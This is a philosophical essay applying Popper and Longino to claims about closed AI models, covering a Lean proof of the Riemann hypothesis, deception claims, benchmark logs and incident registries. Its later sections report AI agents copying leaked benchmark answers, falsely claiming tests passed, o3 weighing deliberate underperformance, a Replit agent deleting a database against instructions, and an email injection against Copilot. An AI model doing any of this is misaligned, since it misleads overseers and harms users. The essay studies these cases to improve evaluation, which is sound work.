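Agreement alone doesn't make a claim objective, because people can agree on something false. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists soon reported that they could see its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on. The readings went on as before. The claim was objective in Popper's older sense because a visitor could test it, and it remained objective after Wood had shown it to be false.

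Much of the remaining tension comes from using "testable" in several senses. When Popper's book appeared in 1934, the statement that there is a mountain range at a given place on the far side of the moon was testable in principle, because some possible observation would count against it, but nobody could make that observation. By October 1959 it was testable by the people who controlled Luna 3. Astronomers in other countries could study the photographs but had no probe of their own. Once the Soviet astronomers had looked, they had actually tested the statement, though not very well.

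Testability in principle is a matter of logic, and World 3 content about the physical world may be testable in this sense even in a locked archive. Whether somebody can test it now depends on instruments, money and permission, so one person may be able to test a claim when another can't. For example, Anthropic can test the claim that its helpful-only model and its finished model have broadly similar capabilities, but outsiders can't. Whether anyone has tested a claim is a question of history. Popper remarked that logic may help to decide whether a statement is testable but has nothing to do with whether anyone makes the effort to test it.

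### Longino's requirements for effective criticism

People may be able to test a claim and still not criticise it well. Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, asked what a community must be like for criticism to make a difference. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions, which are hard to notice when everybody shares them. For example, anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men had driven human evolution took chipped stones to be hunting tools. Others replied that women might have used the same stones to gather and prepare plants. Exposing the assumption took critics who did not share it, because closer study of the stones would not have revealed it.

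Longino set four requirements, which she revised in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

- **Venues.** Critics have recognised places to publish, such as journals and conferences, and the community values criticism about as much as original research.
- **Uptake.** People respond to criticism, and over time they change their views because of it.
- **Shared standards.** Critics and defenders appeal to some of the same public standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
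- **Equality of intellectual authority.** An argument doesn't win because its supporters have power. Longino later called this equality "tempered", since expertise can still count. Her example of failure was Soviet biology in the 1930s, where politics kept the theory that organisms inherit acquired characteristics dominant.

A community's inquiry is more objective, in her view, the better it meets these requirements.

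There is a case that this corrects Popper rather than completes him. According to *Popper's Conception of Scientific Discovery and Its Relation to the Community of Science*, he seems to have taken the social features of science largely for granted. Jarvie criticizes him more sharply for writing that only political power can impair the institutions of free criticism, by suppressing such criticism or failing to protect it. Jarvie answers that science has its own politics, over money, journals and leadership, and that its institutions are firmly closed to people considered inexpert. He cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought that science could not avoid being hierarchical and run by its elders.

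A Popperian can answer most of this fairly well. Popper wrote that the other person has a right to be heard, that we have a duty to answer where our actions affect others, and that society needs institutions to protect freedom of criticism. He also thought that people have something like a moral obligation to write clearly enough for others to argue with them. These views cover venues and uptake in outline, and his admiration for Burke's humble critics partly covers equality. On shared standards, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his demand that scientists agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. Jarvie concedes that Polanyi was describing scientific institutions as they are, whereas Popper was interested in how they ought to be.

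A Popperian would also resist treating objectivity as a property of communities. Better critics are more likely to find the mistake in a theory, but the mistake exists whether or not anyone finds it.

Longino mostly completes Popper's account, because someone can accept all four of her requirements without giving up any of his logic. But she and Jarvie correct him on who has the power to prevent criticism. Editors can do it as well as governments, and so can the owner of whatever critics want to test.

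### Six conditions for public criticism

Popper and Longino wrote mostly about things that have no single owner, such as swans, stars and the human past, so neither had much reason to ask whether critics could get access to the object they wanted to test. Critics of a commercial product have to ask this because its owner can restrict access. The six conditions below combine Popper's and Longino's demands with a requirement for access, though neither of them proposed this list.

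1. **A claim that rules something out.** This is Popper's falsifiability. Longino's shared standards belong here too, because the author and the critic need to agree on what would count as a failure.
2. **A readable record.** This also comes from Popper, who held that people can criticise only what someone has stated, and who valued laboratory test certificates because others can re-examine them. Cavendish's work did not meet this condition until his papers were in print.
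3. **An object that can be tested again.** Popper asked for a reproducible effect, which presupposes that critics can get hold of the thing that produces it. Making access to the object a separate condition is an addition to both philosophers.
4. **Known test conditions.** Popper wanted scientists to describe their arrangements so that anyone who has learned the technique can repeat the test.
5. **Freedom to test and publish.** Popper's free criticism and Longino's venues and equality all contribute to this. Both were thinking mainly of the freedom to argue, and the freedom to run the test in the first place is again an addition.
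6. **An answer to criticism.** This is Longino's uptake, though Popper's duty to respond comes close to it.

A claim is testable in principle if it rules something out. Outsiders can test it now if they also have a readable record, an object they can retest, known test conditions and the freedom to use them, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Most of these requirements can be partly met. For example, a record may be readable but incomplete, or an object may be available for only a month.

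### A melting point

Ordinary laboratory work meets all six conditions so easily that chemists rarely think about them. For example, a chemist might report that pure benzoic acid, a food preservative, melts at about 122 °C.

The claim rules out a pure sample that is still solid at 130 °C. The chemist's notebook records the supplier, the thermometer, and the temperatures at which the first liquid appeared and the last crystal melted. Anyone can buy more of the acid. The conditions that affect the result are well known: impurities usually lower the melting point and widen its range, and heating the sample too quickly makes the thermometer lag behind. Nobody needs permission from the chemist or the supplier to repeat the measurement or publish a different result, and if someone publishes one, other chemists will expect an answer.

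Suppose a second chemist finds that the acid melts between 116 and 119 °C. The first suspects an impure sample and suggests dissolving it in hot water and letting it cool, so that purer crystals form. If the new crystals melt at 122 °C, the dispute is over. If they don't, the chemists can mix their samples. A mixture of two different substances usually melts at a lower temperature than either, so a lower reading would suggest that one of them has been testing something other than benzoic acid. They could do all this in a day or two, and neither would have to trust the other.

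Now suppose the substance is a secret blend that the company which makes it doesn't sell. Customers send in a request, and the company melts a sample in its own laboratory and sends back the temperature. The company claims that the blend always melts at 122 °C. This claim still rules out other melting points, and a customer who receives a reading of 110 °C can record it and, if the terms of service allow, publish it. But the customer cannot purify the sample, choose how fast to heat it or mix it with anything else, and has only the company's word that today's blend is the same as yesterday's. If further requests also come back at 110 °C, the customer has good evidence against the claim, but cannot find out whether the blend, the thermometer or the heating was responsible.

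## Which claims about a closed model outsiders can test

Suppose someone asks a closed model for the factors of 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. People could make very different claims about this, and testing each one would require different things.

1. **This output is correct.** Anyone can multiply 83 by 97. They don't need to know where the answer came from.
2. **The model did this once.** The tester needs a transcript and some reason to think it is genuine.
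3. **It does this at rate r.** For example, it factorises 95% of four-digit numbers correctly. The tester has to put many numbers to the same model.
4. **It does this more than model B.** The tester has to put the same numbers to both models under the same conditions.
5. **It does this because of mechanism M.** Perhaps it tries out divisors, or perhaps it remembers the answer from its training data. The tester has to look inside the model or search the data.
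6. **It never does this.** For example, it never gives wrong factors. No run of correct answers can prove this, but one wrong answer refutes it.

All six claims rule something out, although a claim about a rate does so only if people agree in advance how large a deviation would count against it. No number of failures can refute "The model can do this", because some other prompt might still work, just as failed searches can't refute the claim that unicorns exist. A single success would refute "The model cannot do this", so a developer who says that a model cannot do something dangerous takes a risk that Popper would have respected, provided that other people can look for that success.

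### What access to a closed model is enough for

Michaelov and colleagues also ask which research goals each kind of access can support, and they reach these conclusions:

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Producing solutions that people can verify | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle | Sufficient |
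| Comparing models | Only in principle | Sufficient |
| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle | Sufficient |
| Explaining a model from its internal mechanisms | Insufficient | Sometimes sufficient |

An existence proof shows that something can happen. If a closed product translates a difficult text well, then some system can do so, whatever hidden components helped. Researchers can use the product's score as a target for open models, though the target is unstable. Similarly, one conversation in which a product misleads somebody shows that such harm can happen, but not how often it does.

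A verifiable solution, such as the mathematical proofs Michaelov and colleagues give as an example, is equally useful whatever produced it. Unlike these two goals, the other four involve predictions about the model, and problems arise with those four.

Evaluation means finding out how a model behaves on given inputs, for instance by running a benchmark. A provider can change the model that runs under a given name, and earlier results then no longer apply to it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. They would accept a closed model if its provider let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available and gave credible assurances about both, but they knew of no provider that did. Until one does, a result holds only for the runs the researcher made. Such a result can still be useful, because a tester who sends 2,000 requests in an afternoon gets a fair estimate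 of how the product behaved that afternoon.

A comparison needs two reliable evaluations, and the researcher also has to know what is being compared. One product might beat another at arithmetic because its developer attached a calculator (the credit assignment problem). Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could compare two closed products as wholes if the versions were fixed and the researchers did not try to explain the difference. Customers often want this kind of comparison. The table is stricter because it concerns the language models inside the products.

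Explaining a model from its behaviour runs into both problems, and also a third. Closed products don't provide some of the information that the tests use, such as the probabilities in the camper's sweater example. To test grammar, a researcher could instead ask a closed model which of two sentences is correct, but that is a different task from comparing their probabilities, and it favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

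Nobody can study a model's internal mechanism from text alone, however many requests they send. Open weights let outsiders study what the model computes, but finding out how it came to compute that may also require the training data or copies of the model saved during training.

The first row of the table implies that access to a closed model is enough to refute the claim "it never does this", since one existence proof refutes it. But Popper wanted a reproducible effect, so the critic should look for a prompt that other people can send and that often gets the same reply.

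### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a closed model helped to produce the most famous verifiable solution so far, to the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers. The hypothesis states that all the others have real part ½. A single zero anywhere else would have refuted it. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of these zeros and found that all had real part ½, but this did not prove the hypothesis.

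On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was a four-page note but no paper. Alpöge published the proof only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The code came to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

Checking such a proof is partly a job for people, who have to make sure that the code states the right theorem. This can go wrong in small ways. One version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims, reads as follows:

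For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A correct proof can also be a proof of something else. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code does not even state the main theorem of the paper. One of those papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its code proves only Corollary 5.4. (OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.)

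The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was safer, because specialists had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It amounts to this:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The zeta function has no proper value at 1, so the definition leaves that point out. Alpöge's archive also covers the generalised hypothesis, which is about a larger family of similar functions. Even so, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two short files contain all the claimed results, and the other 175,185 support them.

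Computers do the rest of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof online with the commands for checking it. The full procedure takes roughly 100 GB of memory, but the fastest checker needs about half that and finished in under four minutes on 64 processor threads. Within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). Another mathematician, Rubinstein, posted the scripts for a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with a dated log that includes the problems he ran into.

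None of them needed Claude's weights, training data or system prompt. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anyone who distrusts the agent, or thinks using it may be circular, can type the same commands by hand.

The checking software can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short fake proof that appeared to pass because of a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled Alpöge's code with version 4.33.1, so a critic could reasonably have asked whether the proof relied on such a bug, perhaps without Alpöge knowing. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that people had started to worry that AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean when a real proof was too much work, although Breitner had never seen an agent try unless asked to.

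For this reason the Lean community does not rely on one program. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and a false proof would have had to get past all of them. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Someone could still doubt set theory, but the piles in Popper's metaphor are already deep at this point, and the builders stop here for now.

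### Whether anyone can criticise 17 million lines

At one line a second, Alpöge's code would take more than 200 days of nonstop reading. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that only one of the files contained any comments to help the reader. Alpöge also generated a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, but he thought it unreadable and did not publish it.

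Unlike Percival's encrypted book, the code is still open to criticism, because anyone can open any file and every line has a definite meaning. A machine that checks every step is better at finding an invalid one than a tired referee who checks only some of them.

But mathematicians also criticise a proof by asking which of its ideas the result depends on, whether a simpler one would do, and what else the method could prove. In Popper's schema, such questions lead from the solution of one problem to the next problem. Knowing that a checker accepts a file doesn't answer any of them, so somebody has to understand the argument.

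Outsiders began to work on this at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, the hardest of which is an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The paper's compilers separately used Lean to confirm that the hypothesis follows if that limit is assumed. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the main inequality to 13 further hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright, so the explanation for human readers still has many gaps even though the machine-checked proof has none. An earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement about the same zeros, was easier to read, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how human experts worked through it.

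Other people tried to shorten Alpöge's code. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that the Lean community had removed about a fifth of it by 26 November. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version they had rewritten with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and its readable edition, with documentation and guides, has about 300,000.

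The rewriting let many more people check the theorem, though it did not make the theorem any more certain. Someone with an ordinary 12-core computer and 24 GB of memory can build the compact edition in one or two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a large cloud machine. Rubinstein confirmed that the two versions state exactly the same theorems, and the new one also passed his checks. A person could even read the new version, since Jay estimates that its 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, and people have read longer proofs.

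Readers may not find the proof illuminating. Dehaye, a mathematician who had worked on the zeta function and was attempting a shorter proof of his own, did not think the new one was elegant. He also noticed that more than 2,000 further changes by the community had hardly shortened it. He wrote that Anthropic had beaten him to it "with massive resources". Anyone can check the proof without access to Claude, but Anthropic was much better placed than its critics to improve it.

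### What the proof leaves unknown about Claude

The theorem does not depend on who wrote the code, so the code is poor evidence about its author. Of the six claims, the proof establishes that an output is correct. The claim that Claude produced most of that output rests instead on Alpöge's account and on records that Anthropic holds. There is no particular reason to doubt Alpöge, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But he also chose the approach, and a reader of the Lean files cannot tell which ideas were his. He had Claude write the timeline of the discovery, and warned that parts of it might make no sense.

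Nobody can tell from the proof how many attempts failed, how much computing they used, how often the same system would succeed on another problem of this difficulty, or whether Claude is reliable at anything else. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces an exchange in which someone asked Claude how likely such a proof was within 40 days. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This reply is also a single case, so it shows that Claude can make a confident and very poor forecast, but not how often it does.

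### Restating a claim about deception

Developers and their critics also make claims such as "the model does not deceive users". This has the form of a "never" claim, but one apparent counterexample may not refute it. If a critic produces a transcript in which the model told a user something false, the developer can reply that it was an honest mistake, that the model was playing a role, or that nobody meant to rule out one case in a million. Like Adler's theory, the claim can be made compatible with any behaviour. This is possible because nobody has agreed on a definition of "deceive", whereas everyone had accepted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand.

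One could define deception broadly, as Michaelov and colleagues do when they use the word, in quotation marks, for text that is untrue or misleading, or that misdescribes the model's own past or future behaviour. Every factual error counts on that definition, so the claim that a model does not deceive is testable but obviously false of any current model. One could instead say, closer to the ordinary meaning, that a model deceives when it states something it believes to be false. The claim is then about internal mechanisms, and outsiders cannot test it on a closed model.

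A third option is to pick one kind of deception that leaves visible traces. Programmers often ask a model to change some code and then run the tests. If the model reports that the tests passed when it never ran them, the user is misled, whatever went on inside the model. A claim t about a named version of the model, with stated settings and a public set of tasks, could be:

t: Whenever the model's final message reports that the tests passed, the log of that run contains a test run that passed.

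Now take a particular run, say number 212:

r: In run 212, the final message reports that the tests passed.

p: The log of run 212 contains a test run that passed.

Together, t and r imply p. If r holds but the log contains no such test run, then "r and not-p" is true, which contradicts the claim. Two people who disagree about deception can still agree about what is in the log.

Like the lake without swans, a model that never reports any test results satisfies t. The developer should therefore also state how many runs must contain such a report for the test to count.

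In practice, few developers would make a claim containing "whenever". They might instead claim that at most 1% of such reports are false. If that is true and the runs are independent, a batch of 200 reports will contain at most two false ones on average, and fewer than one batch in 10,000 will contain ten or more. Ten false reports would not logically contradict the claim, but the developer and the critic can agree before the test to count ten or more as a refutation.

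The restated claim is much narrower than the original. A model could pass this test and still mislead people about medicine or about its own abilities, so a developer who wants to make the broader claim needs many such tests on different subjects. The original seemed to forbid more only because nobody had said what would violate it. The critic also needs the log. Someone who runs the model through the API with their own tools will have one, but a user of a chat app may see only the final message.

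## Records of model behaviour: what they must contain and who can read them

The log of run 212 would show whether the model had run the tests, but developers seldom publish logs. Most readers get only a score. Some also get a summary of the run, written by the developer or the model itself. A transcript would give them every input, output and tool action. A full record would add what they need to interpret the transcript, such as the model version, the settings, the date and the grading rule.

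### What a score leaves out

In an invented example, a model passes 62 of 100 programming tasks, and its developer reports a score of 62%. The transcripts show that in 8 of the passes, the model copied the answer from a file that somebody had left on the test machine. In 5 of the failures, the tool for running code was broken, so the model had no fair chance. A critic who counts the copied answers as failures and drops the 5 tasks with the broken tool gets 54 passes out of 95, or 57%.

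Another critic might drop the 8 copied tasks as well, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model could not have found it. That gives 54 of 87, which is 62% again. A third might say that a good model would have worked around the broken tool, and count 54 of 100. These critics can argue about the grading rule because they have the transcripts, while a reader with only the score doesn't know that there is anything to argue about.

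| What the reader has | In this example | What the reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "62%" | Nothing more, without running the test again |
| Summary | "The model passed 62 tasks and struggled with the longer ones" | Whatever its author noticed and chose to mention |
| Transcripts | Everything the model received, wrote and did in 100 runs | The copied answers and the broken tool |
| Full record | The transcripts with version, settings, dates and grading rule | Also whether the grader followed the rule, and how to repeat the test |

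Summaries are risky when the model writes them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 runs in which AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools) did open-ended research. For some tasks, the logs also contained the true result of each experiment. When agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the experiments they called improvements had really beaten their best result so far, compared with 29% in chip design. On the training task, repeating an experiment changed the result by more than most of the agents' ideas did, so the agents repeatedly mistook random variation for progress. As a result, 60% of their follow-up experiments on that task built on improvements that were not real.

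### A transcript entry as a basic statement

An entry in the record of run 212 (also invented), written as one of Popper's basic statements, might say:

> At 14:07:31 UTC on 3 November 2026, the tester's computer received the message "Done. All 14 tests pass." The API gave the model's version as 2026-10-15. The request contained the text in the file input-212, and set the temperature to 0.7 and the maximum length to 4,000 tokens.

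(The temperature controls how much chance there is in the model's choice of words.)

The entry records the version label that the API returned, because the tester could see the label but not the weights behind it. For the same reason, it records what the tester sent, which may not be everything the model received. An entry such as "the model believed the tests had passed" would be like Neurath's report about Otto. To check it, others would have to investigate the model instead of reading the log.

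To refute the developer's claim, the critic needs both this entry and the statement that the log contains no test run that passed. Anyone can check that statement by reading the log to the end, since the log is finite. But if the logging software sometimes misses a command, the developer can blame the auxiliary assumption that the log is complete, and reply that the model did run the tests but the run wasn't recorded.

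### What researchers have found in logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that people infer too much from benchmark scores: that the agent has a certain ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will be safe to use. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the score was calculated correctly.

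Some scores are too high. Agents meant to answer questions by searching the web came across the benchmark's dataset, noted that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, some looked up the repaired code in the project's history. Other scores are too low. A scoring bug made Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was on one set of tasks. On a cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software.

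An outcome can also be right while the behaviour behind it is worrying. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. A grader that sees only the answer can't tell this run from one in which o3 never considered doing so.

A reader needs a record of the inputs, the execution and the outputs. The inputs include the task, the tools, the system prompt and any limits on time or cost. The execution covers every message, tool call and error, with the model's written reasoning where available. The outputs include the final answer and the reason the run stopped. Kirgis and colleagues would also log what the grader received, its rules and its decision, because graders make mistakes too. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct, since the benchmark, the software around the model and the provider may each supply part of them.

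Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent works as an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a written policy. The usual measure, pass^5, is the share of tasks on which the agent would succeed five times in a row. If it succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, 5) ÷ C(n, 5),

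which is the proportion of all possible groups of five attempts that contain no failure. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only about 59%.

The researchers used the logs to find faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a passenger whose name was Evelyn Wilson in one place and Liam Wilson in another. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the models had averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

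That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks would raise the average even if nothing were wrong with them. The faults themselves are better evidence, and anyone can look them up. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had also checked the same 50 tasks. The two teams agreed on 41 of them, including 20 that both considered faulty.

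On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Log analysis is necessary for credible claims about an agent, but not always for credible claims about what it produced. Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that only an agent's success matters by arguing that a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut may not exist. This is convincing for claims about rates and comparisons, but it doesn't apply to a claim such as "this output is correct". For example, nobody needed Claude's logs to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

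People should build better benchmarks, but that isn't enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, and the airline benchmark had been in use since 2024.

Kirgis and colleagues want developers and benchmark organisers to release logs by default, in common formats, and they want a public list of each benchmark's known faults. They accept that some logs contain trade secrets or private information. Publishing test questions also lets later models train on them. In these cases they recommend removing the sensitive parts or giving access only to independent evaluators.

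### Evaluation Cards and the Agent Incident Registry

Two projects from 2026 collect what is already public. One of them, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Each card contains a description of the benchmark, the test settings and facts about the model. It also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are included, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources agree.

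For an ordinary test, the cards require only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length, yet 96.5% of the results lacked at least one required setting. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported anything, so there was no second score to compare. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's score on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported it.

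A complete card is not evidence of a good test. The developer in the invented example could fill in every field, and the card would still show 62%. It has no dedicated field for whether the answers had leaked, though Reuel and colleagues plan to add one. They also worry that developers will present complete cards as proof of quality. The collection isn't exhaustive either, because it contains only results that somebody contributed or that the software could gather. Cards are useful for helping a critic decide what to ask the developer next.

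*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 cases in which AI agents or similar systems went wrong in use, or in which someone showed that they could. Every case has a permanent number, a link to a source and an exact quotation from it, and fields the source doesn't cover are marked as unknown. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. It classes as real harm a case from July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classes this as a demonstration because there was no evidence that any customer had suffered.

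Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 involved real harm, or 24%. It would be a mistake to read this as the risk of using an agent. Across the whole registry, attacks in the wild and accidental failures caused harm in 179 of 202 cases, but demonstrations and responsibly reported weaknesses did so in only 5 of 285. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall although nothing had become safer. Nor can anyone calculate a failure rate from the registry, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues also rule out using it to rank companies or to judge how well safeguards work. (Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

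Anyone can follow the link and check that the source contains the quotation, but this shows only that somebody made the claim. Without the agent's transcript, a critic can do little to test whether events happened as described. Popper would probably have treated many of the entries like reports of sea-serpents, which scientists neither accept nor dismiss.

The registry is more useful for finding new problems. Ninety-two of its cases involved no attacker, such as when an agent deleted files without being told to. Kumar and colleagues compared this with InjecAgent, a security benchmark, and found that all 1,054 of its tests involve an attacker, so a product could pass every test and still delete a database.

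### Whether open weights would make records unnecessary

If developers released their weights, critics could examine the model itself, and it might seem that they would no longer need records of what it did. That depends on what kind of object weights are. *Knowledge as Code*, by the computer scientist Martin Monperrus, treats them as a medium that carries knowledge, and compares them with other media on thirteen properties:

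| Property and test question | Written language | Weights | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: does the knowledge exist when nobody has it in mind? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transmissibility: can people copy it without loss? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Precision: do two competent readers find the same content? | Partly | No | Yes |
| Expressiveness: can it state most of what we know? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
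| Inspectability: can a reader find one piece and read it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Editability: can someone correct one piece and leave the rest alone? | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Provenance: is there a record of where each piece came from? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Composability: can one piece build on another by reference? | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Executability: can it do what it describes without a human interpreter? | No | No | Yes |
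| Verifiability: can a machine check whether a piece is valid? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reproducibility: can anyone repeat that check later? | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Generativity: is it also an instrument for gaining knowledge? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Scalability: can people or machines produce and check it quickly? | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Of the four media compared, code gets thirteen clear passes, written language seven, weights three and oral tradition one. The verdicts on code are generous, because a machine can check a program only if somebody has written a test for it, and 33 of the 41 software projects that Monperrus found to be entirely the work of AI agents had no tests. The study draws on 29,260 transcripts of one developer's agents. These contain private data, so Monperrus released the measuring software but not the transcripts. Other people can repeat the method on their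 own transcripts but can't check these results.

The verdicts on weights are more persuasive, at least on precision, inspectability and provenance. A critic can't point to one of a model's weights and call it false, as they could with a sentence in a book. Only the model's answers can be false, and rewording a question may change the answer.

*Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (Mendling, Leopold and colleagues, 2023) places the design of an algorithm in Popper's World 3, the thinking that produces it in World 2, and the program that runs on a particular machine in World 1. The published design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would then belong to World 3, and a working model to World 1. This scheme suits ordinary programs better than language models, because an engineer can compare a sorting program with its design line by line, but no design specifies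 what each weight in a language model should be.

Popper's lecture included engineering products such as aeroplanes in World 3, so World 3 has room for software too. *A General World Model with Poïesis* (Hehl, 2016) instead puts software in a new world with living things and brain processes, partly because Hehl thought Popper had excluded engineering products from World 3.

Popper's account of Beethoven's Fifth offers a better comparison. Weights are more like the memory traces in a musician's brain than like the printed score. We can find out what a musician remembers by asking for a performance, but not by reading the brain. To discuss the performance afterwards, we need a recording. Similarly, critics who have a model's weights still need transcripts, but they have the advantage of being able to make as many new ones as they like.

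### Who reads a million transcripts?

One person reading Monperrus's transcripts at ten minutes each would need more than two working years to finish. Those transcripts came from a single developer in about eight months, and a large AI company produces far more.

How much a critic has to read depends on the claim. A critic of the claim "the model never does this" can stop at the first good counterexample. For a claim about a rate, a random sample of a few hundred transcripts is often enough. But a sample that size will almost certainly miss a rare event, such as an agent deleting a database once in 100,000 runs, so somebody or something has to search all the transcripts.

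In practice this means another AI model. Shi and colleagues had theirs read each record five steps at a time and pick out what the agent had stated and done, rather than give an overall grade. The model had to quote the record for every item, and ordinary code discarded any item whose quotation did not appear there word for word. The model then answered narrow questions, such as whether a certain action broke a certain rule. It answered each question three times, and the majority answer was used. An agent's claims had to be supported by the result of something it had actually run, not by what it wrote about its work.

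They tested this on a benchmark in which agents had ten hours to train a small model. The benchmark's own auditors had ruled on 90 of the runs and found 11 in which the agent cheated by training on test questions or using a forbidden model. The AI reader flagged 10 of these. It missed one because the record did not include the script that prepared the training data, so no reader, human or AI, could have found the cheating there. The AI also flagged 13 other runs. These may not all be false alarms, since it was looking for more kinds of cheating than the auditors were, including repeating an experiment and keeping the luckiest result. The figures therefore don't show how often it flags a run in which the agent did not cheat.

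The airline tasks give a better idea of how accurate AI readers are. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but also objected to 12 sound ones. Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and objected to 9 sound ones. This comparison probably overstates both models' accuracy, because the human researchers saw an initial list from the AI readers before making their final decisions. The Amazon team's verdicts are a fairer standard. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Amazon on 41 of the 50 tasks, as often as the two human teams agreed with each other, while GPT-5 agreed on 35.

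An AI reader's objection can be criticism in Popper's sense if other people can check it, whether or not the AI understood what it was doing. Popper thought we could judge an idea without asking where it came from, and the same should go for an objection. If an AI reader reports that in run 212 the model claimed to have run a test it never ran, and cites the lines of the log, other people can look them up and reject the objection if it is wrong. If it returns only "7 out of 10 for honesty", they have nothing to look up and would need another log to find out how it reached that score.

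Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent reader, because looking for one kind of behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than carrying out a task of thousands of steps. This is their reply to the worry that someone would have to check the AI reader, and someone else the checker, without end. Popper would add that the checking can stop, for the time being, at a statement that is easy to test, such as "The passenger is Evelyn here and Liam there". "This task is unfair" is harder to test, and two careful human teams disagreed about 9 tasks out of 50.

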